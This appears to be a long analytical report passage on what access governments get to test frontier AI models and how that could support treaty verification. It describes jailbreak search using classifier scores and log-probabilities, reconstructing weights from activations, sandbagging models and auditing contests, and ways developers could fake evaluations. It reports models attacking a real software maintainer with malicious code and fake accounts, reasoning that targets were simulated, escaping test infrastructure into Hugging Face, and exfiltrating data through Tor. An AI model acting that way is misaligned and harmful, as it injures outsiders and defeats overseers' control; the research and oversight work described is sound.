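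Testers need far fewer queries to find a working attack if they can see the classifier's live scores. Suppose an attack needs five changes to a prompt, with ten options for each. If testers can see only whether the classifier blocked the prompt, they may have to try all 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. If they can also see a score that moves a little with each correct change, they can settle the changes one at a time, in at most 5 × 10 = 50 queries. Scores from real classifiers don't track progress this neatly, but even a rough score shows whether an attack that still fails is getting closer to working.

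The institutes found several ways to disguise harmful requests or mislead the filters. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and trained its filters to recognise others. It redesigned its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The institutes built a system that improved attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective one. They also advised Anthropic on the evidence it would need to support its claims about risk.

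### The American agreements of May 2026

The American government extended its testing to more companies on 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as research. NIST said that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", so that it can test the models' abilities thoroughly.

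NIST described the practice as frequent but did not say that the agreements require it. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models. NIST did not name the models or say how many of the evaluations used versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The total is evidence of a busy programme, but it doesn't show how much access CAISI had to the models.

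The agreements also support testing in classified settings. This could let CAISI ask models classified questions, which the British agreed in 2023 not to do. But NIST did not say whether a classified test means running the model on a government computer, which would require the company to hand over the weights.

Other agencies probably do much of the classified work. CAISI leads on unclassified evaluations and is to coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, according to NIST's page for the centre under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Evaluators from those agencies can join CAISI's tests. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes experts from the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government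 Taskforce*.

CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not say which terms had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI gained or lost access.

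Test results might have settled some of these questions, but fewer are now public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. CAISI's page still links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June. CAISI could download that model without the developer's help, so the assessment doesn't show what American companies provide.

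### What UK AISI received for its tests of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. According to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert-level hacking challenges 73 per cent of the time. It also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

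UK AISI did not say which safeguards were on. Filters are less likely to have affected the result because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company used its classifiers only to monitor its partners, not to block their requests. Refusals could still have lowered the score if UK AISI had the ordinary model. The card describes a helpful-only version without any safeguards and lists government organisations among the outside testers, but it explains only in general terms what Anthropic shared with them.

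UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer snapshot, which the institute received later, completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier snapshot had completed it in 3 of 10, and chance could easily explain the difference. But the newer snapshot was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester therefore needs to know which snapshot it is testing as well as which safeguards are off.

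More is known about the July 2026 tests of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute, as a trusted partner, can switch off the developers' filters against hacking, and did so to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) confirmed this for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the models probably still had alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend) and so were not helpful-only versions. UK AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, partly because it had been unclear whether models with such training needed the instruction.

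That turned out to be a mistake. UK AISI had given the models open internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs they took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for lowered safeguards. Accidents like this could make companies more reluctant to grant the access that testers most need. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test its later model Mythos 5.1 before release.

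### What the reasoning text added

In UK AISI's follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran every model with the hacking filters off and could read its full chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The institute had less access in its case study on sabotage, where it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. In the follow-up, it could also read the full reasoning of three later OpenAI models.

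The investigators recreated the July attack with simulated responses, so that nothing the models did could reach the internet. They condensed the record of the original run into a summary that stopped just before the attack. They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Finally, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the attack.

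After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models also sometimes attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. So a tester can't rely on what a model says it would do.

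The reasoning text helped the investigators understand why the models attacked. Depending on the model, the text mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack. Often, it then included an argument that the target was simulated. Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Active filters could have blocked the attack before the testers saw any of this.

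This access did not extend to training. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that Mythos 5's alignment training might work less well on long tasks than on direct questions, but wrote that assessing this would require detailed information about the training process. The New York Times had reported in May that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained.

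The arrangement for sharing evidence could be useful to a treaty inspectorate. A few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could analyse the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. UK AISI also agreed to share the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

### The research memorandum with Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Google DeepMind and UK AISI added a research agreement to the testing they had done together since 2023. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company would share "access to our proprietary models, data and ideas", publish jointly with the institute and hold technical discussions. The planned research covers ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, models that follow instructions but harm the user's wellbeing, and the effects of AI on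 the economy.

UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared data and ideas but not shared models, helpful-only versions or switching off safeguards. The agreement is part of a broader partnership with the British government, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) describes that partnership as a "shared intent" to collaborate. The research could eventually bring deeper access, but so far little has been published about access to Google's models without safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, the most access the company reported giving any outside tester was a version with filters off.

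### Using this access to check a treaty

OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers examine their safeguards to fix flaws before criminals exploited them. By contrast, a treaty party that wants to release a forbidden model benefits if inspectors receive a weaker version or if a filter it promised to turn off is still running.

Such cheating could be hard to notice because the filters run on the company's computers and the tester sees only the final output. An open refusal would show that some safeguard was still active, but a hidden filter that swapped good answers for poor ones would make the model look less capable. UK AISI may be able to request or change a setting, but it still relies on the company's account of what the setting does.

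Comparing the helpful-only version's score with the ordinary model's on the same tasks provides a partial check. If the two differ only in refusal training, the helpful-only version should score at least as high, apart from chance. A clearly lower score would suggest that the developer had supplied a weaker model, or had damaged the model's abilities while making the helpful-only version. But a developer could cheat by weakening both versions on the tasks that the treaty covers and leaving their other abilities alone. Both scores would then be low, and the comparison would not detect the cheating.

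Helpful-only models are still useful for checking compliance with the illustrative treaty's rule against releasing a model above a capability threshold, because they remove one common reason for a low score. But if a model scores below the threshold, inspectors still have to trust that the developer supplied a genuine version.

The monitors' reasoning, the classifier scores and the policy documents are less useful for that rule because they help a tester judge how well a company guards its model, and the rule concerns how capable the model is. They would be much more useful under a treaty that allowed the release of powerful models with strong enough safeguards.

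None of this access helps enforce the ban on undeclared training runs, because the developer chooses which models to hand over. Testing a helpful-only model also makes it harder to check that the model in service is the one inspectors tested, as the rule requires, because a helpful-only model is deliberately different from the public model. Inspectors would need proof that the public model came from the same training, with only the refusals added, and that the developer had not made it more capable in the process.

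## Fine-tuning, internal signals and weights

If a developer has trained a model to do badly on certain tests, testers may not detect this by asking better questions or using a version without refusals. They then have to look inside the model or change it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors should be able to do both. A model accepts far too many possible inputs to try them all, so no finite number of queries can guarantee that a failure is absent without further assumptions. The results also depend on which queries the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

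Casper and colleagues note, however, that while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) more moderately treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because queries give evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. That leaves open when an auditor needs more, though one of the clearest cases is when an inspector suspects deception.

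### Log-probabilities

With log-probabilities, testers need fewer queries to measure how likely an answer is, whether the answer is common or rare. If a model picks the right option 60 per cent of the time, a tester can read that probability from one query with log-probabilities, but without them needs about 2,400 answers to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,400) = 0.01).

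Log-probabilities also help testers search for jailbreaks, much as live classifier scores do. If a change to the prompt raises the chance that the model agrees to a harmful request from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the tester will probably still see only refusals, but can tell from the log-probabilities that the change helped.

The method works best on short answers. A model could write a working cyberattack in many ways, each with a tiny probability, so the tester learns little about the chance of success by looking up the probability of one version. The method is also limited for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning, so the tester still has to generate the reasoning many times.

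The main drawback for the developer is that log-probabilities leak information about the model's design. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. If this list has 8,000 numbers and the model's last step converts it into scores for 100,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), each score is a weighted sum of the same 8,000 numbers. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 8,000 independent directions, however many prompts the tester sends. Anyone with the full scores for slightly more than 8,000 prompts can count these directions and so learn the hidden dimension. The developer can make this harder by returning scores for only the few most likely tokens.

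### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a closed model, the tester uploads example questions with the desired answers. The company's computers adjust the weights in small steps to make those answers more likely, and the tester then queries the adjusted copy. The weights never leave the company. OpenAI already offered customers a service like this for GPT-3.5 when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much changing a model's weights or activations reveals that prompts miss. To get models with known but suppressed abilities, they took Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model that correctly answered 70 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and applied eight "unlearning" methods designed to remove that knowledge. They saved eight snapshots per method and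 added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

For some of these methods, the table shows the share of questions that the best version answered correctly. Guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on weights or activations |
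|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only send prompts to the second model would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about the subject. Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

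The fine-tuning probably uncovered biology the models already knew instead of teaching it to them, since the same attacks raised the original model's score by only one point, from 70 to 71 per cent.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Staff from UK AISI then tried a private prompt attack that most of their co-authors had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The score after fine-tuning is therefore usually a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt could achieve, but it isn't an upper limit, because the private attack beat it on the other five models.

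All these models came from one small Llama model, and larger models may behave differently. Tamper attack resistance, in the last row of the table, is a method for making a model hard to fine-tune. It mostly worked, but the resulting models often struggled to write fluently. A developer who found a way to make a model resistant without this loss of fluency could defeat this kind of test.

Fine-tuning exposes less of a model's design than log-probabilities do, but it can produce a dangerous copy of the model. Che and colleagues cite earlier researchers who removed GPT-3.5's refusals with as few as ten examples. Charnock and colleagues point out that the tester's examples and methods would help an attacker if they leaked. Uploading the examples also gives them to the company, so a government can't use classified material unless the company is cleared to hold it.

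Because the developer runs the training, a dishonest one could also secretly drop the examples that matter and return a model that has barely changed. A tester might slip a harmless invented fact into the training data and check that the model had learned it, but a careful cheat would train on that fact and drop the rest.

### Activations and gradients

A gradient measures how much some result, such as the probability of a harmful reply, would change if one of the numbers in the model or its input changed slightly. A tester looking for a jailbreak can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt are likely to help, instead of guessing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so the method is useful for finding jailbreaks that a person would be unlikely to think of.

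Outsiders can get some of this benefit without access to the closed model's internals. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. But an attack that fails on the closed model might only show that the two models differ, so this method works better for finding flaws than for ruling them out.

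A tester can also change the activations directly instead of searching for a prompt. If no prompt makes the model discuss a topic, pushing its activations towards that topic may show that the model has the knowledge. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) matches techniques like this to the access they require. For example, gradient patterns can expose a backdoor even if the tester has never seen the training code. Another technique, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, and researchers have already used it on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

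Access to a model's internal signals appeals to inspectors mainly because it could provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A tester limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do so. With access to activations, the tester can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier can't tell conservatives from liberals, the model probably lacks the information it would need for the flattery. This is stronger evidence than the conversations, but it isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

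Unrestricted access to activations comes close to giving the weights away. Most of a model's weights sit in layers that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a new list *y* = *Wx*. Suppose that *x* has *n* numbers and that a tester records *x* and *y* for *n* independent inputs. Writing the records side by side as the columns of two tables gives *Y* = *WX*, so

*W* = *YX*⁻¹

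and the tester has copied the layer. Each token of text produces one record. With *n* = 8,000, a single long document could supply enough of them.

An interface that lets auditors run any analysis without copying the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, has to restrict what it returns, and the developer needs a way to challenge requests that would allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Alternatively, auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or they could work at the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation but consider it unfeasible for now. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though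 rival states would have to agree on a system they both trusted.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

UK AISI has tried several of these methods on models built to deceive it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. (Sandbagging means concealing one's true ability.) A red team prepared five models. Two of them, both based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

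A blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging. They could query the models and read their activations but could not train them. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models.

Queries failed to expose the sandbaggers because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers. Training them to copy its probabilities as well made them even harder to detect, so a model whose log-probabilities look like a weak model's may still be sandbagging. Reading activations worked better. Simple deception detectors correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests, but unusual behavior in the honest models also triggered them, and the blue team didn't know which detections were correct.

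The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but their final result was still only two out of five. Fine-tuning on one example of a correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But fine-tuning sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

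That is less of a problem for the illustrative treaty's rule on release, which depends on how capable a model is, regardless of what its developer intended. If fine-tuning raises an honest model's score, the inspector gets a better estimate of its ability. So I would not conclude from the two-out-of-five result that fine-tuning is unsuitable for this purpose.

The greater difficulty is that training restored the hidden ability only when the example came from the same task as the test. A developer could therefore still hide an ability in an area that the inspectors hadn't thought to test.

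The contest resembles a treaty inspection in that a human opponent built the models to fool the testers. But Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They used tests with clear right answers and only ten models across the practice round and the final, too few to estimate how often the methods would fail.

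### Full weights

A developer that gives a tester a copy of the weights has handed over the whole model. The tester can then do everything described so far on its own computers, without a quota and without relying on the developer's promise not to keep logs. It can also ask classified questions and be sure that its fine-tuning really happened.

Governments get this access without asking when a developer publishes its weights. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from China's Moonshot AI. DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on almost all of the 19 benchmarks CAISI used. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI got these results from queries and agent tasks much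 like those used to test closed models, although having the weights allows a deeper examination.

Open weights also let more governments take part, because a country can join a test of an open model without a testing agreement. The international network of AI safety institutes ran its first joint testing exercise in November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean experts led a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered academic knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. Singapore then led an exercise on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, and a third exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents. Everyone can also download the same file, which removes one possible source of dispute between rival states.

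An inspector can't tell from a model's weights how much computation went into training it. A common estimate of the FLOP in a training run is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. An inspector holding a model with 70 billion weights knows *N* but not *D*. With one trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and with 15 trillion, about 6.3 × 10²⁴. If the treaty required developers to declare runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspector couldn't tell from the weights whether this run should have been declared.

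An inspector also cannot tell from the weights what other models exist. The inspector can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and recognise an exact copy elsewhere, but any further training changes the fingerprint. The 16 steps of fine-tuning that restored the biology knowledge in Che and colleagues' models would make a copy unrecognisable by this method. The developer could also have trained a separate model and never disclosed it.

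### What governments have had

Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that there was no known white-box test on a closed model, but some tests may not have been disclosed. In a few cases, firmer evidence shows that companies withheld access. Most of it comes from the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute.

| Access to closed models | What is documented | What is undisclosed |
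|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | No published case of a government institute receiving them | Whether any testing agreement includes them; the survey did not ask |
| Scores from safeguards | Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI live classifier scores by September 2025 | Whether other companies have done the same |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported less than this as their highest pre-release access for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark | Anthropic's practice, since it left the question blank; the terms of CAISI's 2026 agreements |
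| Activations and gradients | The same three companies reported less than this | The same as for fine-tuning |
| Weights | Companies refused the British government's request in 2023 | Whether CAISI's classified tests involve a copy of the weights |

The classifier scores count as grey-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, so the institutes have had slightly more than black-box access. But the scores describe the filters around the model and do not measure what the model itself could do.

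UK AISI has the skills to use more access. Its staff worked on the tampering study and the sandbagging contest, which both used Llama models, whose weights are public. No published account describes a service that lets a government fine-tune a closed model, although UK AISI says good testing requires fine-tuning.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a kind of limit that inspectors could not check with ordinary queries. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that companies would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood their models better and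 had better tools to monitor them. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

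perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the logarithms add up to −4.61, so the average is −1.15 and the perplexity is exp(1.15) ≈ 3.2. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a perplexity of about 1.8.

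OpenAI published the logarithm of this number, also called the loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 raises the probability a model gives the right token by only about 6 per cent on average, so a limit in this range would need precise measurement.

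An inspector would need log-probabilities from the right snapshot of the model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the measure applies to the raw model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The public model and, in most cases, a helpful-only version have since gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The log-probabilities would also have to be genuine. A developer who cut every reported probability by 6 per cent and assigned the difference to nonsense tokens could make a loss of 0.70 look like 0.76.

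The inspector would also need text that the model had not seen. OpenAI used its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), but a rival state would be unlikely to accept a test text chosen by the inspected party. If a model has memorised a tenth of the text, a true loss of 0.80 could come out as 0.72. Memorisation could therefore make a compliant party appear to have crossed a limit, or give a violator an excuse for its low loss. A party that saw the text in advance could also train its model to predict that text badly. The inspector would therefore have to write or collect new text and keep it secret until the test.

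Fresh text is not enough without some assurance about the training data. A developer could leave most computer code out of pretraining, get a poor score on a text full of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. The score also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. If the log probabilities for a passage add up to −200, the loss per token is 0.80 for a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.00 for one that splits it into 200, although both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone agreed to do it.

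Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the figure through their choices about training and test format, and a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

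The figures that oaoage reproduces support the first point well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher.

Perplexity may still be worth measuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR staff member who thinks it is much better than counting computation alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. The illustrative treaty's FLOP threshold has the same weakness. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding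 up AI research. Measuring the first two would require capability evaluations, which again raise the problem of getting full performance from a model whose developer may want it to score low.

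## Time limits, refusals and the legal right to access

A tester who is offered a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it can still learn little if the company allows only five days for testing or withdraws the offer. Testing agreements largely let the company decide how long testing lasts and whether to withdraw access, and in 2026 the US government began to influence these decisions too.

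### How long testers have had

UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation company, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. UK AISI received access to an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic released the model on 29 September, which left five working days. UK AISI used that time to test for misalignment, such as attempts by the model to preserve itself, and for signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. UK AISI then removed key features of the test environments to check what was causing the behaviour.

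Every access level that Charnock and colleagues propose requires at least 20 business days, or four weeks. In a late 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous period that any outside tester had before release. Three companies gave answers that can be compared with the 20-day minimum.

| Model | Longest window | In business days | At least 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
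| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | 11 to 15 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | 16 to 25 | Unclear |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | More than 5 weeks | More than 25 | Yes |

xAI's answer conflicts with the finding by Charnock and colleagues, who worked from public documents, that no frontier company had given outside testers more than 20 business days. xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders can't easily check. The figures also include private testers, and a government institute may have had less time than the longest window in the table.

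### What a short window rules out

More computing power can speed up some of the work. Showing that a model succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts. If each attempt takes 100 queries, testers would need to run about 150 queries a minute to finish in two weeks, or about 420 a minute to finish in five days. A company could allow the faster rate by raising its query cap.

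Repairing a faulty test is harder to speed up because each step depends on the one before. Suppose a full run takes three days, staff spend a day reading transcripts and discovering that a tool is broken, fixing it takes another day, and a second run takes three more. The whole process takes eight days, so a tester who has only five must either report a result from the broken test or leave it out.

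Such faults are common. UK AISI misconfigured the instructions in some runs of the July 2026 hacking tests that led models to attack outsiders. The instructions made it seem that the model could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, when in fact it could.

With more time, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can also design tests for a particular model and adapt them as they learn how it behaves. This makes them less likely to underestimate or overestimate what the model can do. A model may fail a test because nobody has found the right way to prompt it, or it may pass by exploiting a loophole, which makes it look more capable than it is. Under a treaty, underestimating a model could let a forbidden one through, and overestimating it could lead to an accusation against a party that has kept the rules.

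Developers have to assign staff to support the testers, and a long test can delay a release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so an institute with four weeks to test each model would have had to overlap the tests or delay one of the releases.

Even a four-week window can be too short if the model changes during it. UK AISI and CAISI tested an early snapshot of o1, and their findings did not cover the version that OpenAI released. The treaty's rule on release would require the testing period to start when the developer stops changing the model. Inspectors would also need to keep access to the same snapshot afterwards. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of stable access because it lets others repeat a test, which a party accused of breaking a treaty would want to do.

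### Why release is the wrong trigger for some rules

Outside tests can finish before a model's public release but after the developer's own staff have started using it widely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers completed their work on GPT-5 after "broad internal deployment". xAI reported that all outside tests of Grok-4 finished before broad internal deployment, and Z.ai reported the same for tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

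Companies also had very different rules for internal use. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported no formal risk-management requirements for models used only by its staff, while Z.ai applied the same requirements as for public release. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which requires additional safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability or the company forecasts that it will. It said it had no such model at the time.

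A company can use a model it never sells to write software, run experiments and build a stronger successor. Accidents can also happen before a model goes on sale. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models, during a hacking evaluation, exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. A Meta model also reached the internet during a test by the security company Irregular and exploited a weakness in an outside service.

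UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns of risks "emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A rule triggered by release does not address those risks, and a party that kept its strongest model for its own use would never trigger it.

A treaty that limited development or internal use would need an earlier trigger. The size of a training run would work better than the first day staff use a model, because developers have to plan large runs in advance and outsiders can't observe first use. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which Article 51 sets at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The rule still relies on developers to report their runs honestly.

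### What the memoranda promise

Britain has published memoranda with three leading developers, and only one mentions access to models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, records an intention to continue research with UK AISI on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, is more tentative, listing things the collaboration "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information.

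The exception is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Under this 36-month agreement, made in December, Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The phrase is as vague as the "early or priority access" that Sunak announced in 2023. It doesn't specify which version of a model UK AISI will get, how long before release, or how long the access will last, so Google DeepMind could comply by supplying a model the day before launch.

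All three memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding". They leave room for separate binding agreements, and some contracts exist. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers work under non-disclosure agreements before release. Such a contract can require a tester to keep the company's secrets without requiring the company to supply anything.

The public knows the American agreements mainly from press releases. NIST's announcements of the 2024 memoranda and the 2026 agreements don't explain whether a company may refuse a particular request or must give notice before it stops cooperating. The British memoranda are public, and they commit the parties to little.

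In a September 2025 memorandum of understanding, the American and British governments also promised to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. The institutes are to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. A year later, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

### The refusals of 2026

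The US government had shown in June 2026 that it could use the law to cut off foreign users. It imposed temporary export restrictions that effectively barred them from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

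The restrictions on Mythos 5 did not last, and UK AISI was testing it by 25 July. On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour they had stopped every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines involved. The evaluation covered seven models in 122 runs, including 43 of Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent had left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

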